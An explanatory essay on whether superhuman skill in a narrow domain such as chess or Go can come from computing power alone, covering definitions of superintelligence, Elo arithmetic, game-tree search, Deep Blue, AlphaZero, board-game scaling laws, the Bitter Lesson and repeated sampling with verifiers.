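# Whether superintelligence could emerge in a narrow domain from raw computing power and without new architectures

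## What does the claim say, and what do its terms mean?

Stockfish is a free chess program that no human player can beat. According to the release notes for Stockfish 18, it ranks above every human even on old or low-end computers. On the fastest machines, it can search more than 500 million positions a second. It can play only chess and Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the starting position.

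Programs like Stockfish are often used to argue that computing power, applied to kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) program that people already know how to build, could produce a superintelligence, at first in a single field such as chess or mathematics and later perhaps in every field. Stockfish proves part of this argument, because it shows that a machine can be far better than all of humanity at one demanding intellectual task and have no ability at another. It is harder to say whether computing power is the reason, since volunteers have spent years rewriting the program and today's version wins on modest hardware.

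A philosophy lecture from the University of Notre Dame suggests that the superiority of chess machines is, in a way, unsurprising, because machines have long calculated faster than people. On this view, a machine that can rank positions and search through vastly more of them than a person can ought to win at a complex but delimited game. *Is Superintelligence Here Already?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes to the other extreme. It moves in a single sentence from AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at three board games with no human intervention, to the conclusion that AI has already far surpassed human intelligence. That sentence makes at least three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

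### Sufficiency, spread and growth

*Sufficiency* is the claim that enough computing power makes an existing kind of system superhuman in a domain. One can test this by giving such a system more computing power and seeing whether it overtakes the best human in that domain.

Then there is *spread*, the claim that the skill carries over to other domains. Here the test is to train a system in one domain and measure whether it improves in another, where nobody trained it. (Researchers call such an improvement transfer.)

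*Growth* is the claim that the capability keeps increasing without human work. The test is whether the capability still rises when people stop working and the machines keep running.

Stockfish fails the test for spread outright. It has also failed the test for growth so far, because people write the changes that improve it. The release notes for Stockfish 19 report a gain of up to 44 rating points over version 18, and they include a request for readers' help and spare processor time. Stockfish's record on sufficiency is mixed, for reasons that depend on what else may change as computing power increases.

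A program could become superhuman at proving theorems through computing power alone and never learn to run a shop, so computing power could be sufficient for superhuman skill in one domain without that skill spreading to others. The claim about growth, in which machines design ever better machines, has the highest stakes, and its best-known version comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reproduces the 1965 passage in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The argument depends on the word "all", because that is what includes machine design. A chess program does not design machines,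 and getting better at chess does not bring it closer to doing so. For Good's argument to start from a narrow system, either the system's skill must first spread to machine design, or machine design must be its narrow domain.

### Narrow, general, superhuman, superintelligent

A narrow system is competent at one task or one family of tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* adds that such a system lacks general intelligence or the ability to transfer what it learned. That condition is better left out here, because a system that transferred its skill to other tasks would by definition no longer count as narrow, and whether skills transfer should be settled by experiment.

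*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which set out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", classifies AI systems separately by breadth and depth. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a machine that matches people across most intellectual work. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Depth runs from "emerging" through "competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th) and "exceptional" (the 99th) to "superhuman", which means outperforming 100% of humans. The paper doesn't specify how many tasks, or which ones, a system must handle to count as general, and it proposes no benchmark. A follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), offers a taxonomy of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match.

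The word "superhuman" needs a stated task and stated conditions. The essay *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position in which White has extra pieces that cannot accomplish anything. Black moves his king back and forth, and the game is an obvious draw even to people who have only just learned chess. Stockfish scores the position as winning for White. It relies on looking many moves ahead, and it finds the draw only when its search reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. A commenter on the essay explains that the flaw survives because every change to Stockfish must pass a long series of test games, such positions are rare, and code to detect them has not won enough games to justify the extra complexity. So Stockfish is superhuman at winning games of chess but not at judging every chess position.

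Chess at least has a ruler for the distance between players, the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the stronger player's expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw ½) is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

That is the approximation in *Some comments on the Rating system* from FIDE, the international chess federation. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* gives the standard example of a 200-point lead, which predicts a score of 76%. After an event, a player's rating changes in proportion to the difference between the actual and expected scores. The essay on Stockfish's blind spot gives ratings of about 3700 for the program and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen's record peak. The gap of 818 points gives P ≈ 0.991, or about 99 points out of a hundred games.

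That figure is somewhat doubtful, because engines earn ratings like these largely by playing other engines. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3553 under its short time control and 3665 under its very long one. A more basic problem is that a perfect score leaves the rating difference indeterminate under the regulations of FIDE (2023), whose table gives 800 as a notional value. Once a program wins every game against people, those games can no longer show how far ahead it is.

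The usual starting point for defining superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). It defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", a definition the online *Superintelligence Reading Group* repeats in its notes. The definition requires breadth because, as Wilks (2019) pointed out in a lecture at Gresham College, computers have long outperformed people in narrow domains from arithmetic to chess. Without the "many domains", a pocket calculator would qualify.

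On Bostrom's definition, a narrow superintelligence is a contradiction in terms. The grid of Morris and colleagues, however, lists three existing systems under "Superhuman Narrow AI": Stockfish, AlphaZero and AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino-acid sequence. (Deep Blue, the chess computer, and AlphaGo, the Go program, sit one row lower.) Even on that grid, the word "superintelligence" appears only in the general column. "Narrow superintelligence" is best taken to mean performance far beyond the best humans in one domain only. General superintelligence is that level of performance in virtually all cognitive domains. Headlines tend to use one word for both, but establishing the first does not establish the second.

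*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind report, takes "far beyond" to mean well beyond any individual. It compares artificial superintelligence (ASI) with a group of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work for ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform such a group on virtually all tasks and finish perhaps ten times sooner. The report explicitly excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold from ASI.

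Genewein and colleagues use the large organisation as the standard a superintelligence must beat, which reverses an older view of organisations. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom compared machines with the best individual brains. He denied that companies or the scientific community were superintelligences, partly because they do many things worse than one person does, such as holding a real-time conversation.

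Even within a single domain, it matters that the standard is ten thousand experts with ten years and the computers of 2010. In chess, those experts would presumably write a program rather than play Stockfish by hand. Stockfish is far better than Carlsen, but it is much less clear whether it is far better than that team.

Noah Smith uses the word even more loosely in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, applying it to present systems. He argues that they combine roughly human-level language and pattern recognition with a computer's speed and memory, and so can do things no person can, such as reading an entire scientific literature in minutes. He grants that people remain better at some things. This use is defensible, but it allows a superintelligence to have weaknesses that Bostrom's "virtually all domains" would rule out.

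### The technical vocabulary

Most of the systems in this debate are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a very large number of simple calculations. The output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which training changes a little at a time to improve the outputs. The architecture is the structure of the calculation, meaning which numbers combine with which and in what order. One example is the transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models. Making a transformer ten times bigger or training it on different text does not change its architecture.

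Compute is the amount of arithmetic a system does, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is, for instance, a single multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Developers use training compute to build a model, and the finished system uses inference compute each time it works on a problem. A chess program that runs for ten minutes on a move instead of one uses ten times the inference compute, with no new training.

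Much inference compute goes into search, which means generating many candidate moves, proofs or programs and comparing them before choosing one. The compute needed grows quickly with the depth of the search. If every position allowed thirty moves, looking one move deeper without skipping any would multiply the work by thirty.

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, the system generates its experience by playing copies of itself, as AlphaZero did. The ideal scorer is a verifier, a procedure that reliably checks whether an answer is right with little computation. Examples include the rules of chess, which determine who has won, and a program that checks each step of a formal proof. Some tasks, such as writing a good marriage proposal, have no known verifier.

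A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to past results and that relates a system's performance to its compute, data or size. In a common form the error falls as a power of the compute C:

error ≈ a × C^(−b).

With b = 0.05, a value chosen for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining error by about 11%. Genewein and colleagues judge scaling laws highly predictive over a limited range and add that simple ones sometimes break down. Even an accurate law predicts only the quantity in its formula, so finding the point on the curve where a system passes the best human requires a separate measurement.

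### Two readings of "without new architectures"

On a strict reading, "from raw computing power and without new architectures" means using the same code, data and training method with more computation. On a loose reading, only the model family has to stay the same, so a transformer with better data and a new reinforcement-learning method still counts as the old architecture.

People who say that current methods will be enough usually define those methods loosely. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) report that they see no fundamental blockers at the human level "under the current paradigm (broadly interpreted)". They focus on large models that learn by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, and this leaves room for a great deal of invention. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that superintelligence requires software as well as hardware.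 For the route that imitates the brain, he listed suitable learning rules, an adequate initial architecture and a rich supply of sensory input.

The difference between the readings is measurable. According to the notes for Stockfish 17, a user who upgrades from version 14 can analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. None of that gain counts under the strict reading, because it came from software.

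The same holds for AI in general. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year compute per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three. Over five years, the first two factors multiply to roughly 740. Including the third gives growth in effective compute of roughly 180,000 times, or 100,000 if the yearly total is rounded down to ten, as the report does. Someone who holds the strict reading can count only the 740, while someone who holds the loose one can count most of the larger figure, since Genewein and colleagues attribute the algorithmic gains largely to many small changes and less to rare breakthroughs like the transformer.

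Some cases are hard to classify even under the loose reading. According to its release notes, Stockfish 14 is at least 400 Elo points stronger than Stockfish 7, a top program of 2016, which by the formula above means an expected score of 91%. Over those years the developers also changed how the program judges a position, from hand-written rules to a small neural network, while the search around it remained recognisably the same. Whether the gain counts under the loose reading depends on whether one sees the result as an old search program with a better component or as a new structure of computation.

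## How far did computing power alone carry programs in chess and Go?

Chess programs became strong by looking ahead, which takes computation, so chess is where computing power alone first seemed enough to produce superhuman play. Go is also a game for two players who take turns, with no hidden information and no dice. Yet the method that beat the world chess champion never came close to beating the best Go players, however fast the machine. The programs that eventually beat them also used enormous amounts of computing power, but with a different method.

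### How a program searches a game

In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan divides a chess engine into three parts. The first represents the position and generates the legal moves. The second, the evaluation function, scores a position by counting about 100 points for a pawn, 300 to 350 for a knight or bishop, 500 for a rook and 850 to 1,000 for a queen, then adjusting for factors such as an exposed king. This score is crude, and the third part, the search, compensates by evaluating positions several moves ahead instead of the current one.

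The basic search, minimax, lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on down to a chosen depth, counted in half-moves (one move by one player). The program scores the positions at that depth and passes the scores back up. Where it is the opponent's turn, the program passes up the lowest score, because the opponent will presumably choose whatever is worst for the program. Where it is the program's turn, it passes up the highest. It then plays the move with the highest score.

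With b legal moves in each position and a depth of d half-moves, minimax evaluates b^d positions. Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with fewer. Suppose the program has finished with move A and found that it leads to a score of 3 against the best reply. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines leads to a score of 2. The opponent can therefore hold B to 2 or less. No other reply could make B better than A, so the program drops B without examining the rest. (Alpha and beta are the two bounds that the program carries down the tree: the score it has already secured, and the score the opponent can already hold it to.)

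The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If the reply that refutes B comes last among 35, the program saves nothing. In the best case, it always examines the strongest move first. It must still consider all of its own moves, but only one good reply to each, so the tree branches b ways, then 1 way, then b ways again. The total is about b^(d/2) positions, the square root of the full count.

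A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. At a depth of ten half-moves, the full tree has 35^10 positions, or nearly 3 quadrillion, and a machine that evaluates 200 million positions a second would need about 160 days to search it. At best, alpha-beta pruning has to evaluate only 35^5 positions, or about 53 million, which would take the same machine about a quarter of a second.

Even so, depth is expensive. If N is the number of positions a program has time for, the best case gives

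d ≈ 2 × log N / log b,

so ten times the speed adds 2 / log₁₀ b half-moves. In chess, with b = 35, that is about 1.3. In Go, where a position has about 250 legal moves, it is about 0.8.

Better software can reduce the computation needed to search each extra half-move. Regan puts chess's effective branching factor, meaning how many times larger the search becomes with each extra half-move, at about 6 when pruning works as well as it can. That is close to the square root of 35. Programmers lowered the factor further by storing positions already searched, so that the program need not search them again when a different order of moves leads to them. They also made the program search unpromising moves less deeply, which means it is no longer guaranteed to find the same answer as minimax. If such methods cut the factor to 2, a number chosen for illustration, a program running ten times faster could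 search 3.3 half-moves deeper, compared with 1.3 at a factor of 6.

### Deep Blue

In 1977 Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Laboratories built Belle, a special-purpose chess machine. By 1980 it could examine 160,000 positions a second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*, which contrasts this brute-force approach with programs that tried to recognise patterns and form strategies as people do. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who later designed IBM's chess chips, recalls in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) that one of his original goals was to see what would happen if a machine like Belle ran a thousand times faster.

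In May 1997, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It ran on a 30-node IBM supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips and examined an average of 200 million positions a second, compared with two for a human, according to Schaeffer's *A Gamut of Games* (2001).

The speed-up over Belle was a factor of 1,250, which by the formula above adds four half-moves of search depth. Chess programmers used to estimate that each doubling of speed added 50 to 70 Elo points, so this speed-up, a little over ten doublings, would add about 510 to 720. Belle reached master strength, a rating of roughly 2200, in 1983. Adding the estimated gain to that rating gives roughly 2700 to 2900, a range that includes Kasparov's peak rating of 2851.

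That is a surprisingly good fit and probably the best single argument that raw speed won the match. It is not strong evidence, though, because the points per doubling were a rule of thumb, and Belle earned its rating among American players, whose ratings are not quite on the international scale.

Deep Blue also differed from Belle in more than speed. Its designers treated the speed of the individual chip as secondary. They tried to include every evaluation term they could find in chess books, added terms for each known weakness of computer players, and left room for external hardware to address weaknesses found later. Regan mentions one factor they emphasised, "tempo", the ability to keep making threats and improving the position. Grandmasters on the team prepared its openings by hand. After an earlier Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996, the team revised the chip as well as increasing the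 speed before the rematch.

Deep Blue's hardware let it search deeply, but people supplied a good deal of its chess knowledge. Its winning margin was also small. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, and six games are far too few to establish such a lead. Deep Blue showed that a machine of this kind could beat the best human in a match, but the superiority of machines became indisputable only with the engines of the following years.

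### Does more speed keep adding strength?

Each doubling of speed adds less playing strength as chess programs improve. *The New Chess World Champion*, from about 2015, gives an older estimate of 50 Elo points per doubling and a newer one closer to 30. By the Elo formula, an engine should score 57% against a copy running at half speed under the older estimate, and 54% under the newer one.

Test games by the Stockfish project show the same tendency over a much smaller range. According to *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), a 1% increase in speed was worth 2.10 Elo points in games with about ten seconds a side, but only 1.43 points in games with about a minute. Adding processors also brings less than a proportional gain. In the same data, eight threads (streams of calculation running at once) worked with about 83% efficiency. Alpha-beta is hard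 to divide among processors because each cut-off depends on results from branches that another processor may still be searching.

A hobbyist's experiment, *Stockfish and Lc0, test at different number of nodes*, covered a far wider range. In its more than 110,000 games, the engines could examine only a fixed number of positions per move. Stockfish gained less with each doubling of that number, until it gained almost nothing. The smallest gains are also the least certain, since the experiment includes only a few hundred games at 256 million positions per move. Blass (2026), in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a post on a computer-chess forum, puts the gain at about 70 Elo points per doubling in the past and almost nothing for today's top engines. That is an experienced follower's impression, not a measurement, but it agrees with the experiment.

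More computing power may still be improving the moves even though the Elo gain has flattened. Nearly everyone who has studied the question believes that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, two engines that rarely make a losing mistake will draw most of their games, and the faster one will gain little Elo even if its moves are better. Blass wonders whether the gain would return if chess had no draws.

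The claim about sufficiency depends on where the curve flattens, and in chess it flattens well above the human level. In the hobbyist's experiment, Stockfish needed fewer than 100,000 positions per move to beat an engine comparable to a top human player. A modern PC can examine that many in a fraction of a second. Deep Blue examined vastly more, a sign of how much the software had improved since then.

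### Why the same recipe failed in Go

Go is harder to search partly because each position offers more possible moves than in chess. Deep Blue was 1,250 times as fast as Belle and searched four half-moves deeper. In Go, searching four half-moves deeper would require a speed increase of 250², or 62,500 times. Even with perfect pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need about 81 minutes to search ten half-moves ahead in Go, compared with a quarter of a second in chess.

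The larger obstacle was probably the evaluation function, because searching deeper helps little if a program can't judge the positions it reaches. In chess, just counting the pieces gives a rough estimate of who is winning. In Go all the stones are alike, and a large group of them may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on whether the opponent can capture it, which may become clear only dozens of moves later. The textbook *Learning to Play* reports that no scientist managed to find successful rules of thumb for judging Go positions, so programs had to acquire that knowledge through machine learning.

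Shogi, or Japanese chess, helps to separate the two explanations. It has far more possible positions than chess, about 10^71 against 10^47 by the textbook's figures, and more moves to choose from because captured pieces can return to the board. But shogi pieces, like chess pieces, have different values that a programmer can write down. The conventional approach also worked in shogi, but later than in chess. In about 2015, *The New Chess World Champion* described people as "barely fending off computers at shogi" while they still had a somewhat safer lead at Go.

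From 2006, Go programmers partly got around the problem by using Monte Carlo tree search, which in its original form judges a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. This method needs no rules written by experts, and it improves with more computing power. Programs using it reached the level of strong amateurs but not that of the best professionals.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

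DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, replaced much of the random play with neural networks. It first learned from records of human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned entirely by self-play.

AlphaGo Zero has a single network, which takes a board position and produces two outputs. The *policy* is a probability for each legal move. The *value* is an estimate of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The value replaces the hand-written evaluation function. The policy reduces the branching, because the search uses it to focus on a few of the 250 moves.

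The search builds its tree one position at a time. From the current position it repeatedly follows the move with the highest

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n).

Here Q is the average value found so far after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of times the search has passed through the position, and c is a constant that sets how widely to explore. The second term is large for a move that the policy rates highly and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search results eventually outweigh the policy's initial rating. When the search reaches a position not yet in the tree, the program runs the network on it, adds it to the tree and uses its value to update the averages for the moves that led there. After a few hundred rounds, the program chooses the move it has tried most, or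 during training picks one at random with probability proportional to the number of tries.

During self-play the program searches in this way at every move. For each position it records how the search divided its visits and who won the game. Training then adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the visit counts and its value comes closer to the actual result. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, explains that this loop makes progress because the network combined with a search plays better than the network alone, so the network can still learn from the games it generates. The improved network then guides a better search. The loop starts from random play, and people supply only the rules of the game and the design of the system.

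AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero, a more general program that followed within months, used one algorithm and one network design for chess, shogi and Go. In its first published match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Critics objected to the time limit and to Stockfish's settings. In a later match of 1,000 games under better conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost 6, a lead of about 50 points. *Learning to Play* notes that the margin was larger in shogi, and that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero at Go even though it did not use the board's symmetries.

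Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) report in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish searched 70 million, 875 times as many. These counts overstate how much less computation AlphaZero used, because its large network did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's evaluation did at the time. In Go, AlphaZero examined only 16,000 positions a second. At that speed, a program that evaluated positions well and chose well which moves to examine could surpass every professional in ordinary play, so Go had never required Deep Blue's speed.

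Most of the computing power was now used in training rather than during matches. AlphaZero's self-play ran on 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and outside estimates put the training compute of AlphaGo Zero above 10^23 FLOP. It's hard to imagine the result without hardware on that scale. But running a 1997-style Go program a thousand times faster would have let it search about 2.5 half-moves deeper, and it would still have evaluated the resulting positions poorly.

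Researchers had already used most of the program's components, including neural networks, self-play and Monte Carlo tree search. The new element was using the search to produce training targets, which allowed computing power to improve the evaluation that people had been unable to write by hand. Chess programs didn't need this method because people could write a serviceable evaluation themselves. The record therefore supports the claim that computing power was sufficient in chess, with some help from hand-built knowledge. For Go, it supports the weaker claim that computing power was sufficient once somebody had found a method that could use it.

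### Scaling laws on small boards

Nobody outside a few companies could afford to train AlphaZero hundreds of times at full size to measure how much strength additional computing power adds. Jones measured this with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board. Its rules are simple, and the board can be any size.

Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The networks ranged from one layer with a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training, rated them using about 700 million games, and set the rating scale with MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. All the training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards.

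On every board, play remains random at first as training compute increases. The rating then rises by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in compute until play is perfect. Each step up in board size multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by about seven. If the pattern continued, the four steps from 9×9 to 13×13 would multiply it by about 2,400.

Jones had wondered whether there would be sudden jumps, which might have meant that a network had learned some key idea, but he found none. Curves fitted to the small boards also predicted the curves for larger boards, and the error fell quickly as he added boards to the fit. He acknowledges that this smoothness could be peculiar to Hex and its simple rules.

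Jones summarises the slope by saying that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the time (the fitted slope gives 70%). A player with twice the compute also wins two thirds of the time in a toy model where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. Training may work a little like this, by collecting strategies in proportion to compute, but Jones regards the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

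The next test came from Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*. They trained AlphaZero-style programs on Connect Four and on Pentago, in which players try to line up five pieces and rotate a quarter of the board after each move. They repeated each training run six times and rated 1,326 programs in the first game and 714 in the second. They express playing strength as a number γ, defined so that a player's expected score is its γ divided by the sum of both players'. The Elo rating is then 400 × log₁₀ γ, and a straight line on the Elo scale becomes a power law:

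γ ∝ C^α.

Neumann and Gros found α = 0.55 for both Connect Four and Pentago, which means 220 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The exponents are nearly identical even though a player may have 288 moves to choose from in Pentago and at most seven in Connect Four. Jones's Hex data, on the same scale, give an α of about 1.3. Neumann and Gros say the reason for the gap is unclear, but suggest it may lie in the games or in the fact that Jones varied both the depth and the width of his networks while they varied only the width.

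| Game | What doubles | Elo points gained | Expected score against half the compute | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, estimate for about 2005 | Search speed | 50 | 57% | *The New Chess World Champion* |
| Chess, estimate for about 2015 | Search speed | 30 | 54% | *The New Chess World Champion* |
| Hex | Training compute | 150 | 70% | Jones |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training compute | 66 | 59% | Neumann and Gros |

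The logarithmic form seems solid, but a slope measured in one game can't be applied to another. Neumann and Gros attach more importance to the existence of a power law than to their exponents, which better-tuned training might change. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), a follow-up by the same two researchers, restates both sets of results and points out that a developer can use them to work out the training budget for a desired strength in advance. That works only once somebody has measured the slope for that game. All three games are also small enough for programs to reach perfect or near-perfect play, so the experiments show what happens on the way to a known ceiling, whereas in chess and Go the distance to the ceiling is unknown.

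Neumann and Gros also asked how to divide compute between a larger network and longer training. In their data the best network size grows roughly as C^0.62, where C is compute, so ten times the compute calls for a network about four times as large. By this standard AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero were much too small for the compute used to train them. If the law held for Go and chess, networks up to a hundred times larger could have played better after the same training time. It may well not hold, since those games are far more complex than the ones in the study and the programs used a different type of network. But the published training curves of both programs do have long tails with little improvement, which is what we would expect if the networks had stopped benefiting from more training.

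### Exchanging training for search

A program of this kind can use extra compute before the game, in training, or during it, in search. Jones measured the trade-off on the 9×9 Hex board by giving the same trained networks search trees of different sizes, from a single position up to 512. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed only about a fifteenth as much inference compute to play equally well, until its search tree was down to a single position.

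He had expected that improving play would take much less compute at inference than in training, and was surprised that one could so readily substitute for the other. His explanation is that a search during play has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might arise. A developer's choice between them depends on how much the program will be used, because a tenfold increase in training happens once but reduces the compute needed for every move the program plays.

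The exchange has limits because, for any one trained network, strength rises with the size of the search and then levels off, so a weak network can't reach perfect play through thinking time alone. Limited time per move also restricts how large a network is useful. When Neumann and Gros gave all their Connect Four programs the same inference compute per move, larger networks could run fewer steps of search. Playing strength rose with network size only up to a point, and that point came at a larger size when the programs had more compute per move. This may be one good reason for the small networks in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which had to choose their moves in limited time.

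## What must a domain offer before more computing power makes a system superhuman?

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "by a large margin". Chess and Go are two of his four cases. He argues that researchers tend to plan as if the price of computing power were constant, when it keeps falling. If it were constant, the natural way to improve a program would be to build in human knowledge of the subject. This helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge gets in the way of methods that could use a faster machine. A program with less knowledge and more computation then overtakes the one built on human knowledge.

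Sutton's other two cases are speech recognition and computer vision. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech-recognition competition, in which programs with built-in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that used much more computation. In computer vision, researchers once designed detectors for edges and other shapes by hand, but now use neural networks that learn what to detect. Sutton says search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving no matter how much computation is added.

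Genewein and colleagues cite the essay as an argument for scaling, but they object that simply giving brute-force search more compute fails in chess and virtually every other domain beyond toy problems. They attribute breakthroughs to more efficient search, which uses better initial guesses about where to look, rules of thumb, simplified models that shrink the space of possibilities, and learned estimates of a position's value.

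Deep Blue's chess search was not exhaustive, because it pruned its search tree and stopped long before the end of the game.

The two positions are mostly compatible, because Sutton doesn't recommend exhaustive search. He wants methods that find good approximations, and he insists only that "the search for them should be by our methods, not by us". AlphaZero fits both positions because its networks made the search far more efficient and learned from self-play rather than from a programmer.

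What remains in dispute is whether progress continues if compute grows and people stop inventing methods. Genewein and colleagues expect that in practice it will also need qualitative innovations, because the assumptions built into any efficient system eventually limit it. Such assumptions are hard to avoid. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning or optimisation method works best on every problem. A method does well on one class of problems because its assumptions suit that class. They conclude that a specialised system will usually get further than a general one with the same resources. (The theorem covers all conceivable problems, including patternless ones that nobody cares about, so it leaves open how broad a useful method can be.)

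Sutton's history includes several human inventions, such as self-play and the statistical models used for speech recognition. He writes that computation became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use". His essay is therefore good evidence about which kinds of method win as compute grows, but weak evidence that any particular method will keep improving on compute alone.

His four cases are also alike in that a machine can score each attempt, though he doesn't discuss this. It can check whether the program won the game, or whether the transcript or picture label matched the right answer.

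### When repeated attempts succeed

Suppose a system attempts a problem many times, independently, and each attempt succeeds with probability p. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, it takes about 4,600 attempts to have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance is 1 in a million, it takes about 4.6 million. A person who needed a day for each attempt would spend more than twelve years on 4,600 attempts. A machine that made one attempt a second would finish them in 77 minutes. It would need 53 days to make 4.6 million attempts, but a thousand such machines could make them in 77 minutes.

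A right answer is useful only if something can identify it among the wrong ones. If a system is right once in 1,000 attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also one wrong answer in a hundred, then 4,600 attempts will yield about 5 accepted answers that are right and 46 that are wrong. More attempts don't improve that ratio. For most of the accepted answers to be right, the checker must accept wrong answers less often than the system finds right ones, so harder problems need more reliable checkers.

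On average, the cost of reaching a success is

(cost of one attempt + cost of one check) / p.

More computing power helps if computation makes up most of the total in the brackets, but much less if each attempt takes months or requires patients. So the domain needs a reliable verifier that uses few resources, and attempts that a system can repeat at machine speed. It also needs some initial chance of success, because if p is zero, no number of attempts is enough.

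How often the verifier gives feedback also affects p. In a problem with ten steps, a guess at each step might be right one time in ten. If the verifier checks only complete answers, each attempt has a 1 in 10 billion chance of success. If it checks every step, the system needs about 100 guesses in total.

A domain must also leave room above human performance, a requirement the formula doesn't include. Any attentive adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no computer can be superhuman at it. Chess leaves a great deal of room. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. They attribute this to evolution, which prepared people for survival rather than chess. If they are right, the room is likely to be greatest in tasks that never mattered to our ancestors.

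Other writers give shorter lists. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, holds that an AI system can usually learn to reach a goal if people can clearly define the goal or a measure of success. In a Korea Times opinion piece, *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, attributes AI's success in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting to plentiful training data, rapid feedback, and clear right and wrong answers. The data matter mainly because they raise p above zero. Chess can do without them because a player who moves at random will sometimes beat another random player, but a program that typed random characters would practically never produce a proof.

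### Ten thousand attempts per problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let language models of the time try each problem up to 10,000 times and measured coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. They then asked how often one could identify the correct attempts.

One of their benchmarks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults with tests that check each repair. The model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct repaired 15.9% of the faults with one attempt each and 56% with 250 attempts each. The best system at the time, built on stronger models, repaired 43% with one attempt each. More attempts with a weaker model could also be cheaper. Five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model repaired 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o, then a leading model, repaired 24% for $39.

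Coverage often rose by a nearly constant amount for each tenfold increase in attempts. The chance of solving a single problem rises more abruptly. By the formula above, it goes from under 10% to over 99% as the number of attempts grows from 0.1/p to 10/p. We would expect coverage to rise steadily across a set of problems whose values of p differ by many orders of magnitude, because each tenfold increase in attempts then brings a new group within reach.

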